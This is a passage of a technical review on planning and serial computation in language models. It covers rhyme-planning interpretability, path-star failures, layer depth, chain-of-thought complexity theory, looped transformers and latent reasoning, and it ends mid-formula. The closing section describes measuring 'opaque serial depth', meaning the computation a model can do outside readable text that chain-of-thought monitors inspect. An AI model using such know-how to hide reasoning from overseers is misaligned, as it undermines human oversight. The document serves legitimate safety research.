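Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, identifies possible rhymes before writing a line of verse rather than looking for one only at the end. In an example that Anthropic used to explain the work, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's internal activity into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

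The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green" from a different poem. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

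*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly. A model must have an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Detecting the later word inside the model isn't enough. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a classifier could probably predict its future output, but the task requires no plan. The Haiku experiments meet both conditions, because the words before the rhyme changed to fit the new ending.

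Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, only the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. With rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

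Jacopin repeated the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The added word appeared as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. He found his features by a different method from Anthropic's, which might explain why the rhyme stayed the same. But he also replaced everything the model had computed at the line break, at every layer, with the values from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing.

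The best evidence that a language model plans a whole line therefore comes from one model whose weights are not public. Size may explain the difference, since Haiku is probably much larger than any of the models that failed. Even in Haiku, the plan is a single word a few tokens away, which is much simpler than a sequence of moves that depend on one another.

### A planning task that training fails to teach

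Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the usual way of training language models can prevent them from learning to plan. They test this with the path-star task, which uses a map with several separate paths leading out from a centre. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the end of one path, and the model has to write out that path from the centre. If the paths are A–B–C–D and A–E–F–G and the goal is G, the only real decision is the first step, from A to E. That step is easy to find by working back from G, and pointer doubling would need only a few layers for such a short chain.

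Trained models nevertheless choose the first step at random. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this happened with versions of GPT-2 and with Mamba, which is not a transformer, even with only two short paths.

The problem comes from how the model is trained. When it has to predict F, the correct text up to that point already contains E, so it only needs to look up which link leads on from E. It soon learns this shortcut, which works for every step except the first. After that, training on the later steps no longer helps it learn the first one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They found preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens at once solves the problem. The shortcut then fails because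 the model has to predict F before it is given E.

Later work narrows the claim. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirms the failure when each prompt contains a new map, but reports success when the model learns one fixed map during training and then has to find paths on it. Strategic reasoning in an unfamiliar setting is closer to the first case. However, next-token training doesn't rule out learned path-finding in general. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and identified the algorithm it had learned. It is still a conjecture that the path-star failure extends to more realistic planning.

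### Chaining facts without writing them down

Questions that require several facts in a row test serial computation more directly, provided the model has to answer at once. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to take both. In another experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model must therefore have been using the intermediate fact, not just a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

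This kind of chaining is fragile because the layers run in order. The model has to identify Texas early enough for a later layer to look up its capital, and a third fact needs layers after that. Looking up a single fact can already take a large share of the layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that when an answer is several tokens long, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

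Researchers can also give a model more computation without letting it reason in writing, by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Each dot has its own vector at every layer, so the model can do more computation in parallel. But the dots don't depend on what the model has computed, so unlike written reasoning, they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The longest possible chain of dependent steps therefore stays the same.

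Filler tokens might therefore help with a problem that has many independent parts, such as checking several possible answers to an equation. They cannot make a fourth lookup possible if the third one finishes in the last layer. This agrees with Merrill and Sabharwal's result on blank tokens.

### What the later layers do

If models build long chains of steps in a single pass, they should use their later layers more on harder questions. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the contributions of the layers above it changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, much larger than skipping one in the second half. When they skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, the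 computation for later tokens barely changed.

The second half of the layers still mattered for the token the model was about to write. Csordás and colleagues read off a prediction at each layer and found that, from about the middle layer onward, the predictions steadily approached the final one. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the next token's probabilities and add few results that other steps can use.

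They then varied the difficulty, using 20 questions for each difficulty level of a mathematics test and 20 for each number of facts the model had to combine. Neither harder problems nor longer chains of facts shifted the computation towards later layers. Separately, they fitted linear formulas to predict the vectors inside a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters from those inside one with 1.5 billion. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

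These findings are compatible with the Dallas experiment, because a model can chain two facts in the first half of its layers. Twenty questions per level is also a small sample, and an average over them could hide a mechanism that the model uses for only a few questions. Still, if extra layers mainly allow smaller steps, a model with twice as many layers won't necessarily follow a chain twice as long.

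The cause may be training more than architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, and these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. A Llama model with additional mathematics training mostly did not. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports on GPT-2 and Pythia models trained further on a relational reasoning task. When the training did not have to preserve their general language ability, the models used more of their layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier problems. But the pattern also appears outside human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in a protein model with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later layers.

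By contrast, Leela's rating doubles in the last three layers. This may be because a chess network has to complete all its computation in one pass, while a language model can leave some of it to later tokens.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) tested whether learning to reason in writing changes this. It found that the share of layers doing more than refinement stayed about the same across model sizes and levels of task difficulty. It then compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The reasoning versions did not use significantly more of their depth, so their better results probably come from the longer text they write before answering.

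## Writing the reasoning out

A model that writes before it answers can compute more than a single forward pass allows, because each written token carries a result back to the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A chain of *T* tokens therefore allows up to *T* passes in sequence, each building on the one before. With 100 layers and a chain of 1,000 tokens, a calculation can go through up to 100,000 layers.

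However, later passes receive what the top layer works out only through the tokens the model writes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector inside the model holds thousands of numbers.

### What chains of different lengths can compute

Li and colleagues prove their main result by having a transformer simulate a circuit, one gate per token. Suppose a circuit's two inputs are 0 and 1. One gate reverses the first input, and another checks whether the reversed value and the second input are both 1. The model first writes the first gate's output, 1. In the next pass, attention retrieves that 1 and the second input, a small network combines them, and the model writes the final answer, 1. A circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens, but a deeper circuit doesn't need a transformer with more layers. The wiring is stored in the codes that mark each token's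 position, so the proof allows a different model for each input length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) bounds how the power of a chain of thought grows with its length, using a single model for all input lengths. With a chain of *t* tokens, the model can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their vectors. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate a chain of *t* tokens on an input of *n* tokens in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

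| Chain length for an input of *n* tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | Nothing outside TC0, as in a single pass |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | Every regular language, including the five-cup problem |
| Proportional to *n*² | Whether a route exists on a written map |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

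Logarithmic chains add little because few are possible. For an input of 1,000 tokens, such a chain might have ten tokens. If each is one of two symbols, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a shallow circuit can examine them all at once. It checks whether the model would have written each chain and outputs the answer from the one that passes. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that logarithmic chains stay within TC0 if the model stores its numbers in a fixed-point format. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit but say they know of no problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

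A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 possibilities, so the trick fails. It is also long enough to write down the arrangement of the cups after every shuffle. This is a gain over a single pass only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

The last row of the table also includes deciding who wins a game when the input lists every position and legal move, since a long enough chain of reasoning can work backward from the final positions. The row does not include chess generalized to boards of any size.

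To see whether trained models benefit in the same way, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of five-object shuffles. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. Models that learned to write the running result solved the task even with few layers. Some of this gain could have come from the extra training signal in the written steps, so they also trained models to output the running result at every position without reading it back. This helped, but much less than a chain did.

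### The best possible accuracy without a chain

These theorems show that a useful chain exists, but not that a particular model's answer depends on the text it writes, since the model could reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification. *Ceiling of a Task* addresses this by examining how well any model could perform without the content of its chain.

The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth can reach on randomly drawn inputs, provided its size grows no faster than a given power of the input length. Running a transformer any fixed number of times is equivalent to such a circuit, so it cannot beat the ceiling. The paper distinguishes three degrees of seriality, which lists of cup shuffles can illustrate:

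- A task is *inherently serial* if every shallow circuit gets at least some inputs wrong. These inputs may be very rare. Suppose almost every list contains at most three shuffles that move anything. A shallow circuit can pick out those three and combine them, so the ceiling is close to 100% even though some lists defeat the circuit.
- A task is *average-case serial* if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of long inputs. With all 120 possible shuffles of five cups, a circuit can count whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. This leaves 60 possible answers, so the ceiling is about 1 in 60, twice the rate of blind guessing.
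- A task is *maximally serial* if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs. This is the case for A5, the 60 shuffles made with an even number of swaps, because counting swaps then reveals nothing. Guessing is right 1 time in 60, and so is the best shallow circuit.

All the claims that these tasks are serial depend on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The paper proves three theorems that hold for any transformer, however it learned the task.

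Under the Necessity theorem, if someone replaces a model's finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The original chain may have taken thousands of passes to write, but the answer now depends only on a simple replacement followed by one pass, which together form a shallow circuit.

By the Depth theorem, no shallow process can closely imitate a chain that lifts a model above the ceiling. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on long lists of A5 shuffles. If a shallow process could write nearly the same chains with nearly the same probabilities, the model would do nearly as well reading that process's chains, which is impossible because the ceiling is 1.7%. So for any shallow process, there must be some set of chains that it and the model produce at rates at least 88 percentage points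 apart. No training method can therefore compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. There is still only a conjecture about how fast the chain has to grow.

According to the Locality theorem, the model has done all the serial work by the time the chain ends. It produces its answer in one more pass, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain.

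### Erasing, cutting and shuffling chains

The researchers first tested this on small four-layer transformers. The models learned to write the running product, the single shuffle equivalent to all the shuffles so far. With this chain, they were right every time on A5 lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

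Models that learned to answer without a chain could follow only about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, even though their training included the correct running product at every position.

The researchers also trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. None of these models did better than guessing. The theorems don't explain this, because a chain half as long as the input still grows with the input. A four-layer network can also combine far more than two shuffles in one pass, as the models without a chain had shown. The failure must therefore come from what the models learned in training, and it suggests that models learn more easily from chains with very small steps.

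Larger models had trouble even when they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen3 models the same problem in words, as a list of rotations of an object, with tables showing the effect of each rotation. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. No model was right more than 7.5% of the time on longer lists. Without written reasoning, no model exceeded 3% on lists of any length.

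The models had not learned to solve the problem in one pass, so that last figure is not evidence of the ceiling. Without a chain, they did just as badly on two control problems that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. Any list of four rotations is also short enough for a shallow circuit to solve.

The same caution applies to the paper's tests on mathematics, where nobody knows the limit of what a model can solve in one pass. The researchers let four open reasoning models write their chains, changed the chains, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 69 on the 2025 problems. This is good evidence that the models used what they had written, but it doesn't rule out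 that a model could solve these problems in one pass.

When Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on 2024 AIME problems was cut short, its accuracy closely followed the share of problems for which the correct answer had appeared in the text before the cut.

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| First 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| First 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

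Given only a short piece of the chain, the models could seldom complete the remaining work in one pass. If they had usually computed the answer at the start, with the later steps contributing nothing, accuracy should have been high even then.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. Each step depends on earlier ones, but their order matters mainly while the model is writing. Once the chain contains a sentence such as "So the answer is 204", the model only has to find it, and it can do that wherever the sentence appears. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, even though the correct answer was still present in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. Token shuffling breaks up the sentence that states the answer, so nothing marks the correct number as the answer among all the other numbers in the text.

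*Ceiling of a Task* attributes this fall to the serial work needed to put the tokens back in order. But the paper also proves that shuffling can have opposite effects on two models that write identical chains, so the fall alone cannot establish the cause. The models may just be bad at reading scrambled text.

### How a chain becomes a search

Each step of a running product follows from the last by a fixed procedure. Strategic problems usually require choosing between several possible steps, some of which don't lead to a solution. A chain of thought can handle this by recording a search.

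In the three-block puzzle from the beginning, C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B on C. A model might propose moving B onto C because that is part of the goal. It writes down the new arrangement, checks it, and finds that A is now under two blocks. It backtracks by noting that the move was a mistake and copying out the original arrangement. It then sets the subgoal of clearing A, so it puts C on the table. The model can't delete the failed attempt, but it can be useful because later passes can use the record that this move has already been tried.

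Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If a chain gives the state after every step, a checker can compare each state with the one before it. It can check all the steps at the same time and combine the results in one pass, even when one pass could not have produced the chain. *Ceiling of a Task* applies this to process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a written solution. If the chain skips over a long calculation, the checker has to do that calculation itself, and one pass may not be enough.

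Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied how such habits affect reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 46 from 3, 7 and 25. They looked for four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target (46 minus 25 is 21, which is 3 times 7). Under the same training, a small Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model of the same size. Qwen showed these habits before the training, while Llama mostly lacked them.

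The researchers then gave Llama worked examples that contained the habits, and after that it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. But Countdown is a small puzzle with answers that are easy to check, and the same habits may matter less where a model can't tell whether a line of thought has failed.

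### Learning steps from the final answer

Reinforcement learning often rewards only a correct final answer, which gives no direct information about which steps were good. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that such a reward can still be enough for a model to learn step-by-step reasoning. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward only if that chain contains the starting point.

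Following the links forward is the efficient solution, but the reward doesn't require it. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a model can earn an almost perfect reward even if it usually steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards and almost never changes chains, because it wanders for a long time but still finishes in the right place. They nevertheless prove that training leads the model to follow the links forward, provided enough of the examples are easy ones that start near the end of a chain.

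A simplified calculation shows why easy examples matter. Suppose an untrained model chooses the correct link 60% of the time, and after one wrong step it is lost and equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it follows the whole route correctly 36% of the time, so choosing links more accurately noticeably increases the reward. From 20 steps away, it follows the whole route correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. The reward is almost a coin toss, and a small improvement in accuracy barely changes it. Once the model has learned the step from easy examples, it can repeat that step over any distance.

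In the theorem, training time with easy examples grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, training time grows exponentially. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer and assumes it is already slightly more likely to step forward than backward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, using systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems was not enough. So a model can learn from easier problems than the ones it will face, but the difference in difficulty can't be too large.

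The proof shows how a model can learn to follow a path reliably, which a planner needs, but not how it can learn to choose one. The two chains in the theorem have no forks, so the model never has to choose between several forward links. That choice is the whole difficulty in the path-star task from the previous section.

### Which tasks gain from a chain

If writing out reasoning helps because it adds serial computation, it should help most on tasks with many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared short direct answers with written reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens in three models that don't reason unless asked. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the models wrote out their reasoning.

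| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Within each mathematics test, too, writing out the reasoning helped more on problems with more steps. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered MATH problems directly, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on those with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With a chain, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The advantage remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the school problems, so memorised answers don't explain it.

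Kurtulush had also predicted that chains would hurt performance on questions that mainly require knowledge, but they caused no significant loss on those tests and little or no gain. The models already did well on these questions with direct answers and may have seen some of them in training, so the small differences are weak evidence about how much computation the questions require. Kurtulush cites a much larger analysis of more than 100 papers by Sprague and colleagues, which also found that chains help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

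The only significant loss was in programming, with the smallest model, and Kurtulush doesn't explain it. The comparison was less clean there because a direct answer could be up to 256 tokens long and a program is itself a series of written steps. Oddly, without a chain, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.4% of the problems while the much larger model from the same family solved only 62.2%, so the instructions or the scoring may have affected the result.

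For strategic tasks, this suggests that writing out the reasoning helps most when a decision depends on a calculation, such as following a sequence of moves and replies. It should help less when the model only needs to recall a standard opening or a well-known rule.

### The price of a longer chain

The computation needed for a chain grows faster than its length, because in standard attention each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. Making a long chain ten times longer multiplies the number of comparisons by about 100. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it is probably impractical to run a large model for a number of passes that grows as a power of the input length.

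Theorists let the written reasoning grow indefinitely, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can process at once, such as 256,000 tokens. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means about 810,000 lines of play, too many to fit even at one token per line. A model that searches in writing therefore has to ignore nearly all the possibilities, and the quality of its search depends on which ones it ignores.

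Mistakes also stay in the text. If a model writes down one wrong arrangement of the cups and applies all the remaining shuffles correctly, its final answer will be wrong, because a shuffle never turns two different arrangements into the same one. Later steps can look consistent with the error. The model can recover only if it returns to the faulty step, and nothing in text generation guarantees that it will.

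Finally, a chain can grow without getting closer to an answer. The wandering model that Ran-Milo and colleagues describe keeps visiting the same points, and its chain can grow to any length without the task becoming harder. Length is also a weak measure of how much reasoning ordinary models do. In Kurtulush's tests on MATH, the average chain grew from 558 tokens for problems with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more, but across individual problems the correlation between length and number of equations was only 0.22. Restating the question or repeating a summary adds tokens and therefore forward passes, but the calculation advances only when a new step uses the result of an earlier one.

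## Reusing layers and reasoning without words

A written token carries only a small part of the top layer's result into the next forward pass. Several research groups have therefore built models that take extra serial steps without turning every result into a word. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Coconut, a method from Meta, uses the top layer's vector as the next input instead of a token. The full-bandwidth transformer still writes tokens but feeds the vector back in with each one.

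### Running the same layers again

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers. Two prepare the input, four form a block that repeats, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "7 + 5 × 2 =". The first two layers convert the "=" token into an input vector that also contains information from the earlier tokens. The software then creates a working vector filled with random numbers. The four-layer block combines the two and outputs a new working vector, which goes back into the block together with the same input vector. After the last loop, the final two layers use the working vector to predict the next token, which should be 17. With 32 loops, the signal passes through 2 + (4 × 32)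 + 2 = 132 layers. All the tokens go through the loops together, so attention can move information between them in every loop.

The block needs the original input on every loop to keep the process stable. Geiping and colleagues compare this process to gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections and needs the data for each one. They varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so that users could choose a different number later.

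More loops improved accuracy, but on some tests the gains levelled off. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 49.1% at the lowest loop count in the comparison, 69.5% at the second highest and 69.9% at the highest. On a test of common sense, the gains mostly stopped after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming continued to benefit. Looping didn't make up for limited training, though. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on five times as much text, scored 82.8% on ARC-Easy.

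Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained their Ouro models for much longer, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. After each loop, a small extra network called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop processing the token there.

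For example, suppose the gate gives 10%, 50% and 60% after the first three loops. The probability of having stopped is then 10% after one loop, 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55% after two, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 82% after three. If the user sets the threshold at 80%, the token leaves after the third loop, having gone through 72 layers in the smaller model. With a threshold of 50%, it would leave after the second.

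With four loops, the smaller Ouro model roughly matched Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. It scored higher on school mathematics problems (78.9% against 72.9%) and MATH-500 (82.4% against 59.6%), but lower on the knowledge test MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). Some of the lead in mathematics may come from differences in training data, since the last stage of Ouro's pre-training included many worked solutions. Four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a model with more than 5 billion, so looping mainly saves the memory needed to store the model.

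Zhu and colleagues also ran the models with more loops than in training. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "Thinking" models write a chain of thought as well as looping. OlympiadBench is a set of very hard science and mathematics problems.

| Loops | 1.4B base model, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
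| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 (as in training) | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

The very low scores with one loop don't show what an ordinary 24-layer model could do, because these models learned to use several loops. Scores fall after five loops, so letting Ouro loop for longer is not enough to make it reason better.

Training with more loops is difficult too. Zhu and colleagues started with eight, but training became unstable, so they reduced the number to four. Reinforcement learning didn't significantly improve the scores. One problem was that the fast text-generation software used for this training is designed for models in which every token takes the same route. Fixing the number of loops at four solved that problem but still didn't raise the scores, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after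 their earlier training.

### More steps but no more knowledge

To find out what looping improves, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people and measured how many facts the models retained. Models with and without loops both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not increase their capacity for knowledge.

Loops did help models combine what they had learned. In another experiment, models had to find the remainder when the value of a nested arithmetic expression is divided by 23. For instance, (5 × 7) + 4 is 39, so the answer is 16. The models had to answer without writing any steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for expressions of three lengths.

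| Model | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

A signal passes through 12 layers in each of the last four models, but on the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than 12 different layers. A likely reason is that every step of the calculation uses the same arithmetic rules. A looped model can learn these rules once and apply them on each loop, while an ordinary model has to learn them again in every layer that might need them.

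The same should be true of chains of facts. In the Dallas example, a looped model that identifies Texas too late to look up its capital gets another chance on the next loop. Looping might also help with planning, where the same rules for moves apply at every step, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Passing on a vector in place of a word

In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the extra steps run from one position in the text to the next. Suppose a prompt describes a map on which A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E, and asks for a route from A to E. The last token of the question goes through all the layers. An ordinary model would then turn the top layer's vector into probabilities and write a word, perhaps "B". Coconut instead uses the vector as the input at the next position, where it goes through all the layers again. This repeats several times before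 the model returns to writing words.

A written step has to name one point on the map, so a model that names B must backtrack later to explore C. A vector can in principle represent B and C together, and then D and E, so the model can explore both branches at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* cites two theoretical studies that found this ability in Coconut-style models.

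Coconut makes training slower because the computer has to compute each vector before it can start on the next position. When a model learns from existing text, the computer already has all the tokens and can process every position at once. *A Formal Comparison* found looped transformers easier to train and used them for its experiments.

Wang, Cai and colleagues proposed the full-bandwidth transformer in August 2026. Suppose it has just written "B" while solving the route problem. An ordinary model would start its next pass from the standard vector for "B". The full-bandwidth transformer uses a learned gate to mix that vector with the top-layer vector from which it chose "B", which might also record that C was almost as promising. The text looks like an ordinary chain of thought, but it shows only part of the information passed from one step to the next.

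There is little evidence yet about how much this helps. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 with the same accuracy or better, but the effect disappeared after the model learned to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would shorten the reasoning too.

### Parallel steps and random samples

*A Formal Comparison* proves that a looped model whose number of loops grows as (log *n*)^*k* for an input of *n* tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*, the class for threshold circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. The same holds for Coconut. A written chain of that length is limited to the next class down, TC^(*k*−1). Looped models gain this advantage by doing all the operations on one level of a calculation at once.

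The proof divides the written chain into short pieces. If *n* is 1,024 and *k* is 2, the chain has about 100 tokens, which makes ten pieces of ten. As with the logarithmic chains in the previous section, a shallow circuit can check every possible version of a piece at once. Each piece adds only a fixed number of levels to the circuit, so the whole chain provides about ten steps of parallel computation, compared with 100 for the looped model.

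This is an advantage only if the two classes differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The looped model also has to be wide enough to hold all the results on a level, and the theorem allows a different model for each input length.

The researchers trained small models on four tasks to test whether the advantage appears in practice. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shuffles" means combining a list of 64 shuffles into one, and "edit distance" means finding the lowest cost of turning one string of letters into another.

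| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a route exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Six loops are just enough to combine 64 shuffles in pairs until one is left. The comparison is not entirely fair to the written chains, because the shorter ones skip steps, and the cup-shuffle experiments in the previous section showed that models learn poorly from such chains. A loop also takes more arithmetic than a written token because it recomputes the vectors for the whole input. *A Formal Comparison* argues that a loop and a token still take similar amounts of time, because hardware that writes one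 token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory.

One advantage of written chains is that they can use randomness. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model can run random trials in its reasoning. To estimate how often a poker hand wins, for example, it could repeatedly write out a random deal of the remaining cards and note the result. For a hand that wins half the time, 400 trials typically give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. The steps inside a looped model or Coconut involve no random choices, so the same input always leads to the same result.

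*A Formal Comparison* proves that for some counting problems, a written chain can produce reliable estimates and latent steps cannot. The proof again depends on an unproved assumption, that random methods can estimate some counts that no fast method can estimate without randomness. It also assumes that latent steps contain no randomness, but Geiping's model starts from random numbers, although its designers wanted the result not to depend on them.

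### Measuring the computation between words

Developers watch for dangerous behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, so it matters how much a model can work out between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through readable text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give a more specific version.

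They count simple operations that combine two numbers, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer in unusual designs. Adding up eight numbers takes three rounds: four additions, then two, then one. A sum of *d* numbers therefore takes log₂ *d* rounds, rounded up. Each transformer layer has several long sums that have to wait for one another. Four of them run over roughly the width of the vectors, and another, in attention, runs over all the tokens. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of width *d* and a context of *S* tokens, this gives approximately

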